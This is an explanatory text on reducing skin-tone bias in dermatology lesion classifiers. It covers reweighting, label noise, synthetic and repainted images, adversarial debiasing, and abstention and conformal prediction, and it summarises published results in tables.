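Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining sometimes helped even when the retraining set looked as unbalanced as the training set. They concluded that the benefit came mainly from better balance between the groups. When both sets had the same group balance, retraining didn't improve on ordinary training.

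Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) produces some of this balance without group labels. It gives each image a weight proportional to

e^(−γ*p*) / number of images with the same label

where *p* is the original classifier's confidence in the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4 and two images with the same label, one with a confidence of 20% gets about 16 times the weight of one with 90%.

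Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compared these methods with their own, called POTER. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the blond-hair test and in Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
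| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |

Every method performs far better than ordinary training, and on Waterbirds the best four are less than a point apart. But these benchmarks have many more images from rare groups than a dermatology team is likely to have.

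Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a situation closer to the invented classifier's. In most of their tasks, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The exception was a set of ovarian follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 training images. These are some of their results for the worst group:

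| Task | Before correction | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Tumour tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The methods helped on the tissue images, where the misleading cue was the colour each hospital's process gave them. They barely changed the blond-hair results, where the misleading cue was the person's sex, which is much more visually complex. Delzer and Bender had to retrain the last layer on images the network had already seen, which probably reduced the benefit.

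They also couldn't choose settings reliably. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer who compares 20 settings this way will mostly be choosing by luck. Automatic grouping didn't solve the shortage of group labels either, because it produced no usable labels for four of their nine datasets.

### When the hard images are mislabelled

An image can have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong. Methods that use only the loss can't separate these cases. If 10% of the invented classifier's training labels are wrong and the first stage of Just Train Twice predicts the true diagnosis for every image, its list of mistakes will contain 100 images, all of them mislabelled. The second stage will then give those wrong labels extra weight.

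Adversarial reweighting is less sensitive to isolated label errors because it gives similar images similar weights, but it can still upweight a cluster of wrong labels. Using group labels doesn't prevent this. If many of the dark-skin images are mislabelled, their loss stays high, and group DRO keeps adding weight to them until the network memorises the wrong labels. Last-layer retraining uses a small balanced set, so each error has a large influence. With four images per group, one wrong label affects a quarter of that group's data.

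Jo and colleagues measured the damage by randomly changing training labels in Waterbirds. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

| Method | No labels changed | 10% changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours before retraining the last layer. This works poorly when the wrong labels are concentrated in rare groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Once most of a group's labels are wrong, the labels of an image's neighbours are likely to be wrong too.

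POTER weights training images by their features rather than their loss. It uses a reference set of validation images, mainly from rare groups, with known groups and correct labels. A training image gets more weight if its features closely match those of reference images with the same label. A harmless mole mislabelled as a melanoma should look unlike the reference melanomas and so get little weight. With 60% of the labels in the rare groups wrong, POTER still reached 78.3%.

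Label errors concentrated in a rare group are a realistic risk for skin images because annotators working from photographs may miss redness on dark skin, as Li and colleagues suspected. These errors would follow a pattern, whereas Jo and colleagues changed labels at random. If the same annotators label the reference set, POTER will copy their mistakes. Jo and colleagues also say their method needs a representative reference set and that missing groups remain an unsolved problem.

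### Correcting for disease frequencies

Under label shift, where only the disease frequencies change, the developer can correct the classifier after training by multiplying its confidence in each diagnosis by

frequency in use / frequency in training

and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In the earlier example of a move from a specialist hospital to a general practice, the multipliers are 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 for "malignant" and 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 for "benign", so a 60% confidence in "malignant" becomes about 6%. With only two diagnoses, this has the same effect as moving the threshold. With hundreds, it can change which ones come first.

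If the developer doesn't know the local frequency, they can estimate it from unlabelled images. A classifier that catches 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of benign lesions will flag 14% of all lesions when 5% are malignant. The developer can therefore work backwards from 14% flagged to 5% malignant.

The estimate fails if the classifier is less accurate on the new patients. On dark skin, it might catch only 70% of melanomas and wrongly flag 30% of benign lesions. At a clinic where 5% of lesions are malignant, it would flag 32% of all lesions. Using the light-skin error rates, the developer would put the melanoma rate at 27.5%. Correcting for that rate would make the classifier raise even more false alarms.

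### Adapting to a new clinic

Rikhye and colleagues, who had found that differences in disease mix explained much of their Google model's drop in accuracy, also tried several ways to recover it. They used a fifth of the new cases for adaptation and tested on the rest. The table shows how often the model's top three diagnoses included the correct one:

| Adaptation | Photographs by clinicians | Photographs by patients |
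|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Match the old training cases to the local mix, retrain, recalibrate | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Add randomly chosen new cases, retrain | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Add mostly new cases of rare conditions, retrain | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, then recalibrate | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Add mostly new cases of rare conditions, retrain only the last layer, recalibrate | 85.9% | 84.2% |

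Recalibration adjusts the model's confidence for each category of condition. Rikhye and colleagues say it requires only the expected frequencies, but they fitted it on new cases that already had diagnoses, so their gains of four and eight points may be larger than frequencies alone would produce.

When adding cases, favouring conditions that were less common in the original training data than at the new clinics gave an accuracy 9.5 points higher on clinicians' photographs than choosing cases at random. On patients' photographs the difference was three points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Retraining only the last layer did as well as retraining the whole model and needed much less computing. The adaptation did not change how the model's accuracy varied between demographic groups, so these results are evidence about unfamiliar diseases and not about skin tone.

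Retraining the last layer probably worked because Google's network had already learned from 204 conditions. Kunwor and colleagues, whose features were narrower, repeated their test on unfamiliar conditions with only ten labelled images in each of the seven categories, instead of several thousand in total. The neighbour score is the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that have the same label, minus the share expected by chance.

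| Source of the features | Ten images per category | Full training set | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on skin cancer | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| MONET (dermatology) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The middle columns show balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.14. Both dermatology foundation models did at least as well with 70 labelled images as with thousands. The cancer-trained network scored close to guessing either way. But even a score of 0.41 is too low for clinical use. Kunwor and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so retraining the whole network might have done better.

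### How to spend a small labelling budget

If the developer of the invented classifier can pay for 100 more diagnosed images of dark skin, two inexpensive steps should come first. One is to check the diagnoses of the existing 50 against biopsy reports. With equal group weights, each of those images counts as much as 19 light-skin images, so a single wrong label has a large effect on training. The other is to compare several foundation models on the images already labelled, using the neighbour score, and start from the one whose features best separate the diagnoses.

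The new training images should show what the existing ones lack. For melanoma on dark skin, that means lesions on the palms, soles and nails, and harmless marks from the same places. Otherwise the classifier could learn that any dark mark on a sole is malignant. Choosing images this way distorts the disease frequencies in the training data, so the developer should correct for local frequencies afterwards.

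Some of the 100 images should go into the test set rather than training. The newer version of the classifier has a 20% error rate on dark skin. On the first of the invented learning curves described earlier, 50 extra training images reduce this to about 17%, and another 50 reduce it by only about one more percentage point. Putting the second 50 into the test set would narrow the uncertainty in the measured error from about ±10 percentage points to about ±7.5. These test images should come from a random sample of the clinic's dark-skinned patients, because deliberately chosen rare cases would give a misleading error rate.

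The developer also shouldn't use the test images to choose settings. Trying only a few settings and comparing them by cross-validation is safer. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on most of the training images and checks the result on the rest. In the variant with no dark-skin images, the first ones obtained should go into the test set. If the classifier already does well on them, the remaining money may be better spent on a larger test. If it misses most of the melanomas, the developer knows to retrain it before anyone uses it on patients with dark skin.

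## How to edit or generate images to stand in for missing skin tones

Reweighting can't help the version of the invented lesion classifier that has no dark-skin training images, but its developer can still edit the light-skin images, generate new ones, or train the network to ignore skin tone. Each method relies on an assumption about how disease looks on dark skin, and the classifier will make mistakes where that assumption is wrong.

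### Repainting the skin around a lesion

Attia and Mukherjee built their system, CAMEO, around an editing method called ChromaSwap. It assumes that the skin around a lesion says nothing about the diagnosis, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute a heat map for each image, showing which pixels most influenced the answer.
2. Add noise too faint to see and compute the map again. If the two maps differ a lot, mark the image as unstable.
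3. Blank out the corner where HAM10000 images often contain a ruler, and treat the strongest connected region of the map as the lesion.
4. Copy the lesion pixel for pixel and repaint everything else as textured skin, in a tone from Fitzpatrick types I to VI.
5. Train a new classifier on the originals and the edited copies together.

About a quarter of the maps were unstable, and the images they came from each contributed two edited copies instead of one, because the classifier's estimate of the lesion's location seemed least certain for those images. Attia and Mukherjee edited images of both melanomas and other lesions. In a version that repainted only the melanoma images, the classifier appeared to overfit to the painted backgrounds.

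One test of how much the background affected the diagnosis placed 150 lesions on six painted skin tones each. The ordinary classifier changed its answer in 19.8% of the 900 cases, and the one trained with ChromaSwap in 5.4%. Repainting all 342 test images once lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points over five training runs, and the ChromaSwap classifier's by 2.1.

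They then varied what they painted around the lesion:

| Background in the edited training images | Original test images | Repainted test images |
|---|---|---|
| No editing (average of five runs) | 82.7% | 74.5% |
| Textured skin tones | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Random backgrounds not based on skin tones | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| One flat colour (an earlier version) | 78.7% | 56.4% |

Random backgrounds worked as well as skin tones, so the benefit came from making the background useless as a clue, not from showing the classifier dark skin. The flat colour probably failed because it was an easy new clue, although that version also differed in other ways.

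The repainted test favours classifiers trained on repainted images, because those images have the same blurred edges and artificial texture. The computed lesion outlines were also rough. On average, the area shared by the computed outline and a dermatologist's was only 42% of the total area the two covered. Some of the ordinary classifier's errors may therefore be due to badly cut-out lesions instead of skin tone.

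On 100 real dark-skin images, the ChromaSwap classifier got 66 right and the ordinary one got 64. With so few images, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. But the results showed no sign of the large gain seen on painted skin. A third classifier, trained on 6,998 unedited images instead of 1,548, got 82 right. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its larger training set covered a wider range of images. However, this classifier did worse than the others on HAM10000, so its lead may be specific to these 100 images.

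ChromaSwap changes the skin around a lesion but keeps the lesion's colours and borders from the original photograph, which usually showed a light-skinned patient. A classifier trained on the edited images can therefore learn to ignore the surrounding skin without learning how disease looks on dark skin. ChromaSwap also can't change a lesion's type or its location on the body, so it can't turn a photograph of a mole on the back into one of a melanoma on the sole of the foot.

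Attia and Mukherjee propose using the method for eczema and pressure injuries too, because their signs are hard to see on dark skin. But the method assumes that a lesion's colour stays the same across skin tones, and that assumption is weakest for these conditions. Eczema changes colour with skin tone, so painting brown skin around a pink patch would train the classifier on the wrong colour.

*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) tries to avoid this by editing more than the background. Its method learns from unlabelled photographs to separate the colours in a picture into adjustable factors, such as blood flow and the camera's white balance. It can then estimate how the same condition would look on different skin. Nobody can photograph one lesion on two skin colours, so developers can only check these estimates indirectly, by comparing the edited images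 with real lesions on other people.

### How a diffusion model generates images

A diffusion model creates a new image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, a developer mixes real images with varying amounts of noise:

noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The image is almost clean when *a* is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when *a* is close to 0. A network receives the noisy image, the value of *a*, the diagnosis and the skin tone, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image of melanoma on dark skin, the developer supplies those two labels with pure noise, and the software removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

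Many systems strengthen the effect of the labels by using

prediction without labels + *w* × (prediction with labels − prediction without labels)

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.10 without labels and 0.12 with them, a *w* of 7.5 gives 0.25. Amplifying the difference in this way makes the images more typical of their labels but usually less varied. The loss of variety is a drawback for melanoma, where unusual cases are the easiest to miss.

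In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models on labelled skin photographs from Hawaii and California, and on unlabelled photographs from those two states, Australia and Colombia. They generated equal numbers of images for each demographic group but kept the original mix of diagnoses. They then trained the classifier on three synthetic images for every real one.

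In their best-known results, the detection rate for three skin cancers improved by 27.3% on new images from the original population and by 63.5% on the Australian images. These are relative figures, so an improvement of 27.3% would raise a detection rate of 40% to about 51%. They also come from an experiment on sex imbalance, in which the training data had at most 100 images of the under-represented sex.

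In a similar experiment on skin tone, Ktena and colleagues found that synthetic images improved or maintained fairness. They tested this on real photographs, but only from the population that supplied the labelled training images, because the Australian and Colombian sets had no skin-tone labels. The study therefore supports using synthetic images when some real dark-skin images are available, but it doesn't show whether dark-skinned patients in other populations would also benefit.

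Three dermatologists also examined 488 of the generated images. They judged about half good enough to diagnose, and their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of real images. Ktena and colleagues don't break this comparison down by skin tone, so the generated images of dark skin could have been worse than average.

### A recent attempt with 1,407 images

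A developer with few images can adapt a general image generator. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the generator's large tables of parameters and trains a small correction to each. Training a 1,000-by-1,000 table directly would mean adjusting a million parameters. LoRA can instead train a 1,000-by-4 table and a 4-by-1,000 table, which have 8,000 parameters in total, and use their product as the correction.

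Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer Classification*, used LoRA to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on 1,407 images they classed as dark skin. They generated 808 more such images and added them to an archive of 17,728. A classifier's accuracy rose from 85.45% to 92.14%.

This is weak evidence of better cancer diagnosis on dark skin. The classifier had to separate lesions made of pigment cells, including harmless moles, from all other lesions, and a classifier that always answered "other" would have been right 82% of the time. The two accuracy figures also come from different validation sets, the second of which included synthetic images. Only about 4% of the combined images were synthetic, too few to explain the whole rise in accuracy. But each figure comes from a single training run, and AUROC fell from 0.977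 to 0.948. Accuracy can rise while AUROC falls if the new classifier's threshold happens to be better placed.

It is also doubtful that the 1,407 images show dark skin. Shabu and colleagues selected them by ITA, which can misclassify shadowed skin as dark. They classified 1,639 images as type IV, 55 as type V and 1,352 as type VI. A real group of patients would be unlikely to include far fewer people of type V than of either type IV or type VI, so many of the "type VI" images are probably just dark photographs. *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024) reports no images of types V or VI in the same archive, though this may refer only to images with a recorded skin type.

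Shabu and colleagues used only real images to test software that outlines lesions. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones rose from 0.82 to 0.85. They don't report either result by skin tone, and no dermatologist checked the generated images. They list both tasks as future work.

### The generator needs the missing images

The main objection to generating images is that a generator would have to learn how lesions look on dark skin from the images that are missing. This is partly why Attia and Mukherjee chose to repaint photographs instead. They also point out that a generator can alter a lesion's border or colours while the image keeps the label "melanoma". An automatic check could easily miss the resulting labelling error.

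The objection is nearly decisive for the variant classifier. As an earlier section explained, its training data fit two opposite rules for diagnosing dark skin equally well. A generator trained on the same data will produce images that follow some rule, but the data can't be used to tell whether that rule is right. The original classifier has 50 dark-skin training images, perhaps ten of them melanomas. A generator could turn those ten into 5,000, but if none of the ten was on the sole of a foot, it would have no example of how a melanoma there looks on dark skin.

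*SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI* (Kabir, 2026) extends HAM10000 with 10,000 generated images, half of medium skin and half of dark skin, with diagnoses in the same proportions as in the original. Kabir made them with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The images can help researchers test a training method, but HAM10000 has too few dark-skin melanomas to show whether the generated ones are accurate.

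A general-purpose generator brings in information from outside the medical dataset, but it may underrepresent dark skin too. Patient Care Online's *AI-generated dermatologic images show poor diagnostic accuracy, underrepresent skin of color* describes a test of four generators on 20 skin conditions. Only 10.2% of the 4,000 images showed dark skin, with shares of 8.7% for Stable Diffusion and 38.1% for Adobe Firefly. A developer can correct the share by requesting dark skin more often, but that doesn't make the images show the disease more accurately.

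Mohamed Akrout made a related criticism in Fast Company Middle East in 2026, warning that synthetic images can make a dataset look diverse without showing diseases as they appear on real patients with dark skin. A classifier trained on them could still fail on those patients. His team had reported in *Diffusion-based Data Augmentation for Skin Disease Classification* (2023) that a classifier trained only on synthetic images was about as accurate as one trained on real ones. The two claims are compatible because a generator can reproduce what is common in its training data but misrepresent what is rare.

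Expert inspection helps but has limits. *When expertise fails*, a study of whether people can recognise AI-generated pictures of vitiligo, notes that the field has no standard benchmark for telling biologically valid images from merely plausible ones. A dermatologist who has seen few melanomas on dark skin may also accept an inaccurate picture of one.

### When other images can supply the information

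The circularity objection is weaker when the generator has some relevant images to learn from. Photographs of eczema or harmless moles on dark skin show how a camera records that skin and how pigment changes contrast. A generator could combine this information with the shapes and textures of melanomas on light skin. This assumes that skin and lesion combine in the same way across diseases, which is more plausible for a raised mole on an arm than for a dark streak under a nail.

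Synthetic images can also partly make up for a shortage of real ones. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023) tested this on classifiers that distinguish nine skin conditions. A classifier trained on 32 real images per condition, plus ten synthetic images for each real one, did about as well as one trained on 64 real images per condition. But its accuracy was only 29.4%, compared with 11% for guessing, and the benefit varied by condition. If synthetic images helped the invented classifier by a similar amount, adding them to its 50 dark-skin images might work about as well as having 100 real ones.

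A developer can test the method on a skin tone that has real images. Suppose they have 300 images of type IV skin. They could remove these from the training data, generate replacements from the lighter types, and train one classifier on the replacements and another on the real images. If the first does much worse on a separate set of real type IV images, there is little reason to trust the same method for type VI. Similar performance would be encouraging but not conclusive, because type VI is further from the available data. The developer should also train a classifier with the same number of synthetic light-skin images, to check that any gain comes from the change in tone.

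### Training the network to ignore skin tone

A developer can try to remove skin tone from the features a network computes instead of adding images. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) proposed this for lesion classifiers to reduce bias while images of dark skin remain scarce.

The usual method is adversarial training. One part of the system computes features, a second uses them to diagnose the lesion, and a third tries to work out the skin tone from them. The third part trains to reduce its own error, while the first trains to minimise

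diagnosis loss − λ × skin-tone loss

The minus sign rewards features that help with diagnosis but make skin tone hard to predict. A larger λ removes more information about tone, along with any disease information tied to it. The method needs images of several skin tones, usually with tone labels. It can't teach the variant classifier to ignore dark skin, because that classifier's training data contain no images of dark skin.

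Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) combined adversarial training with features from LesionCLIP, a foundation model for dermatology, in *LesionTABE*. They trained on one collection of photographs and tested cancer detection on another. Their fairness score is the lowest detection rate of any skin-tone group divided by the highest, averaged over malignant and benign lesions. A score of 1 means the rates are equal across groups.

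| Source of the features | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| General image network | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| LesionCLIP | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The combined method also had the best balance between fairness and accuracy, with a balanced accuracy of 71.8%. But only nine of the 1,212 images in the cancer test set showed types V or VI, and only two of those showed type VI, one malignant and one benign. If the score treats each type as a separate group, misclassifying that one benign image makes the benign ratio zero and limits the overall score to 0.5. The improvement from 0.42 to 0.56 is therefore very weak evidence about dark skin.

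The test set for telling eczema from psoriasis was better because it had 104 images of types V and VI. The ratio of the lowest to the highest balanced accuracy across skin tones rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but on held-out images from the training collection it fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Balanced accuracy on the outside images was 62.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method reached a ratio of 0.92, but with lower accuracy.

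Attia and Mukherjee tried a similar method, using the brightness at the edge of each image as a stand-in for skin tone. It scored 73.4% on their repainted test images, about the same as ordinary training and well below ChromaSwap's 81.0%. That comparison favours ChromaSwap because its classifier had trained on repainted images. Brightness at the edge also depends on the lighting and the instrument, so the method may have removed information about those instead of skin tone.

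Removing skin tone can do harm when a sign of disease looks different on different skin. Suppose a violet patch is eczema in 80% of cases on dark skin, but in only 10% on light skin, where it is usually a bruise. A classifier that uses skin tone can label violet patches "eczema" on dark skin and "bruise" on light skin, with error rates of 20% and 10%. Without skin tone, it has to give all violet patches the same label. If 90% of the violet patches in the training data are on light skin, the best single label is "bruise", which is wrong for 80% of the violet patches on dark skin.

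A difference in disease prevalence between the groups causes another problem. If the features contain no information about skin tone, the classifier must label the same share of lesions malignant in both groups. If 20% of the light-skin lesions and 5% of the dark-skin ones are malignant, the error rates for the two groups must then add up to at least 15 percentage points. The developer can reduce this problem by weighting the training images so that both groups have the same mix of diagnoses. Balancing the diagnoses only across the whole dataset isn't enough.

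### Edited and generated images as test sets

In a counterfactual test, the developer changes one thing in an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. For example, recoloring only the skin around a mole should not change the diagnosis from benign to melanoma. If it does, the developer has found a fault without collecting images from new patients.

Testers should also count false alarms separately from failures to recognise disease, because the two would harm patients in different ways. GPT-4 raised a false alarm when Akrout's team darkened the skin around a benign mole. In *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, another model, LLaVA, recognised melanoma on lighter skin but could not do so confidently on darker skin.

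Counterfactual images can also help explain individual errors. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an audit that used them to find what influenced five melanoma classifiers. All five relied partly on features that doctors also consider important, including darker pigmentation and more colours. Their reliance on these features is reassuring on light skin, but a classifier that measures darkness without comparing the lesion with the surrounding skin could raise more false alarms on dark skin. An audit could check this by changing each separately.

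The edit itself can cause a false result, so a tester should also cut out each lesion and repaint the surrounding skin in its original tone. If the classifier's prediction changes as often as it does with a darker tone, the classifier is probably reacting to the artificial skin or the cut edge.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A classifier that calls every lesion benign passes because its answer never changes, but it misses every melanoma. Even for an accurate classifier, passing shows only that recoloring the skin doesn't change its answers on lesions photographed mostly on light skin. Its detection rate for melanomas that grew on dark skin is still unknown.

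Generated test sets have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers Through GenAI-based Image Synthesis* (2025) describes a diffusion model that can generate images balanced by sex, age and Fitzpatrick type for testing melanoma classifiers. With 10,000 generated dark-skin images, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance. If the generator and the classifier were trained on the same archive, both may misrepresent melanoma on dark skin in the same way, and the classifier would score well because its errors match the generator's.

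Computer graphics can produce test images without learning from photographs. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) simulates layers of skin with adjustable colour, blood content, hair and lesion shape, then renders them as an image. A tester can darken the skin without changing the lesion's shape, and knows the correct outline because the simulation generates it. In tests of lesion-outlining software, the simulated images produced similar trends to real ones. But the results depend on how well the anatomical model matches real skin. If the simulated lesions omit a feature of real melanomas on dark skin, a classifier can pass every test and still miss that feature in a patient.

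## How to let the model abstain, and what abstention costs

A developer who can't show that a classifier recognises melanoma on dark skin can still let it abstain on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Those cases usually go to a doctor instead. Abstention can prevent errors, but if most of the declined cases come from one group, that group loses much of the system's benefit.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

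A selective classifier is an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to withhold its answer. The usual rule is to answer only if the confidence reaches a threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines the two quantities that the threshold trades against each other, which for simple right-or-wrong answers are

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

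A developer can set the threshold by choosing the coverage. For the classifier to answer 80% of cases, they run it on, say, 1,000 images it didn't train on, with or without diagnoses, sort the confidences from highest to lowest, and use the 800th as the threshold.

Developers can also decide when the model should abstain by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of a referral. This approach goes back to Chow's "reject option" of 1970, which *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) places at the start of the field. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a referral, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. This rule works only if the classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

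A threshold set on light skin may fail on dark skin with either approach. Suppose the invented lesion classifier, tested on 1,000 light-skin and 60 dark-skin images, gives these results at a threshold chosen for 80% coverage on light skin:

| | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 800 | 40 | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Dark skin | 40 | 12 | 67% | 30% | 30% |
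| Everyone | 840 | 52 | 79% | 11% | 6% |

Abstention nearly halved the overall error rate but did not lower it for dark-skinned patients. On dark skin, the classifier withheld a third of its wrong answers and a third of its right ones, so it did no better than if it had abstained at random. This can happen when a misleading cue, such as dark surroundings, makes the classifier confident for the wrong reason.

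### How a confidence threshold can widen the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the worst group often gained little. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a task about recognising blond hair in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

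They explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. (Confidence here is on a scale where 0 means completely unsure.) With a threshold τ, the model abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ, so

accuracy on answered cases = share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

For example, suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1:

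| Group's average margin | Accuracy, all cases answered | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The group that starts at 84% accuracy gains more from abstention than the group that starts at 60%. The group that starts below 50% loses accuracy because most of the model's confident answers for that group are wrong.

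This matters for melanoma on dark skin, where accuracy can be very low even before the model abstains. DeepDerm, one of the classifiers Daneshjou and colleagues tested, detected only 23% of malignant lesions on dark skin. If its margins were roughly symmetric, a confidence threshold would lower that share among the malignant lesions it still classified.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group after they used group DRO, the worst-group training method, to make accuracy similar across groups. The variant classifier has no dark-skin images to train on, so its developer can't use this method.

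Changing how the model measures confidence can also help, but not reliably. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested models that classify a photograph by comparing it with text descriptions. They set one confidence threshold for all groups, aiming for 80% coverage, the share of images the model answers. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, the usual confidence measure, the difference between the two highest class scores, left coverage of the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using only the highest score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about two points. On NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six settings, the same change reduced the shortfall by at most about four points and raised error in the worst setting by five to seven points.

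Sahoo and colleagues also compared each measure with one that mixes random noise into the confidence. With enough noise, the model refuses cases at random and coverage becomes equal for every group, so equal coverage is a poor goal by itself. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test skin images, so developers would have to repeat the comparison on their own data.

### Accuracy and coverage under the CAMEO filter

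A classifier can also abstain because an image looks unfamiliar. Attia and Mukherjee measured familiarity with R², which accepted 63 of their 100 real dark-skin images.

The ordinary classifier, trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, got 64 of the 100 images right. It was right on 51 of the 63 accepted images (81.0%) but only 13 of the 37 refused ones. The filter therefore removed 24 of the 36 errors, along with 13 correct answers. The classifier did worse than a coin toss on the refused images, so withholding those answers was sensible.

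The published accuracies imply the same breakdown for two other classifiers they tested:

| Classifier | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Refused, right | Refused, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, balanced training set | 51 | 12 | 13 | 24 |
| Trained with ChromaSwap | 50 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| Ordinary, larger unbalanced training set | 54 | 9 | 28 | 9 |

For the classifier with the larger training set, the filter would withhold 28 correct answers to prevent nine errors. The filter uses features from the classifier trained on the balanced set, and images unlike those in that set aren't necessarily difficult for a different classifier. A developer should therefore test a filter with the classifier it will be used on.

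Attia and Mukherjee argue that a model "cannot fairly be penalised" for failing on data foreign to its training. This argument has some merit for explaining errors. The balanced classifier scored 84.8% on ordinary test images and 81.0% on the accepted dark-skin ones, which suggests that unfamiliar images caused much of its poor result. With only 63 accepted images, though, the 95% interval for the 81.0% figure is about 70% to 89%.

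The argument is much weaker for judging the system, because refused patients are still part of the target population. Out of 100 dark-skinned patients like those in the test, 51 would get a right answer, 12 a wrong one and 37 none. On the ordinary test set, only about seven in 100 would get none. Reporting only the 81% accuracy on answered cases leaves out that difference, and a developer could raise the figure further by refusing more patients.

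Evaluations therefore have to report error and coverage together for each group. A classifier that answers only five of the 60 dark-skin images and gets all five right has a dark-skin error of zero, but it is almost useless to dark-skinned patients. Evaluations should also break down both figures by diagnosis. For example, a filter based on HAM10000's mostly early lesions might reject advanced melanomas, which need attention soonest.

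### Giving a set of answers

A classifier can also give several possible diagnoses instead of declining altogether. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe the standard calibration procedure:

1. Take *n* labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
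2. Give each one a score that is high when the classifier did badly, such as 1 minus its confidence in the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every diagnosis whose score doesn't exceed the cutoff.

With 99 calibration images, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a confidence of at least 15%. An image with confidences of 60% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 10% for a fungal infection and 5% for scabies gets the set "eczema or psoriasis".

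The method works because the score for a new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of cases answered, so "inclusion rate" is clearer.

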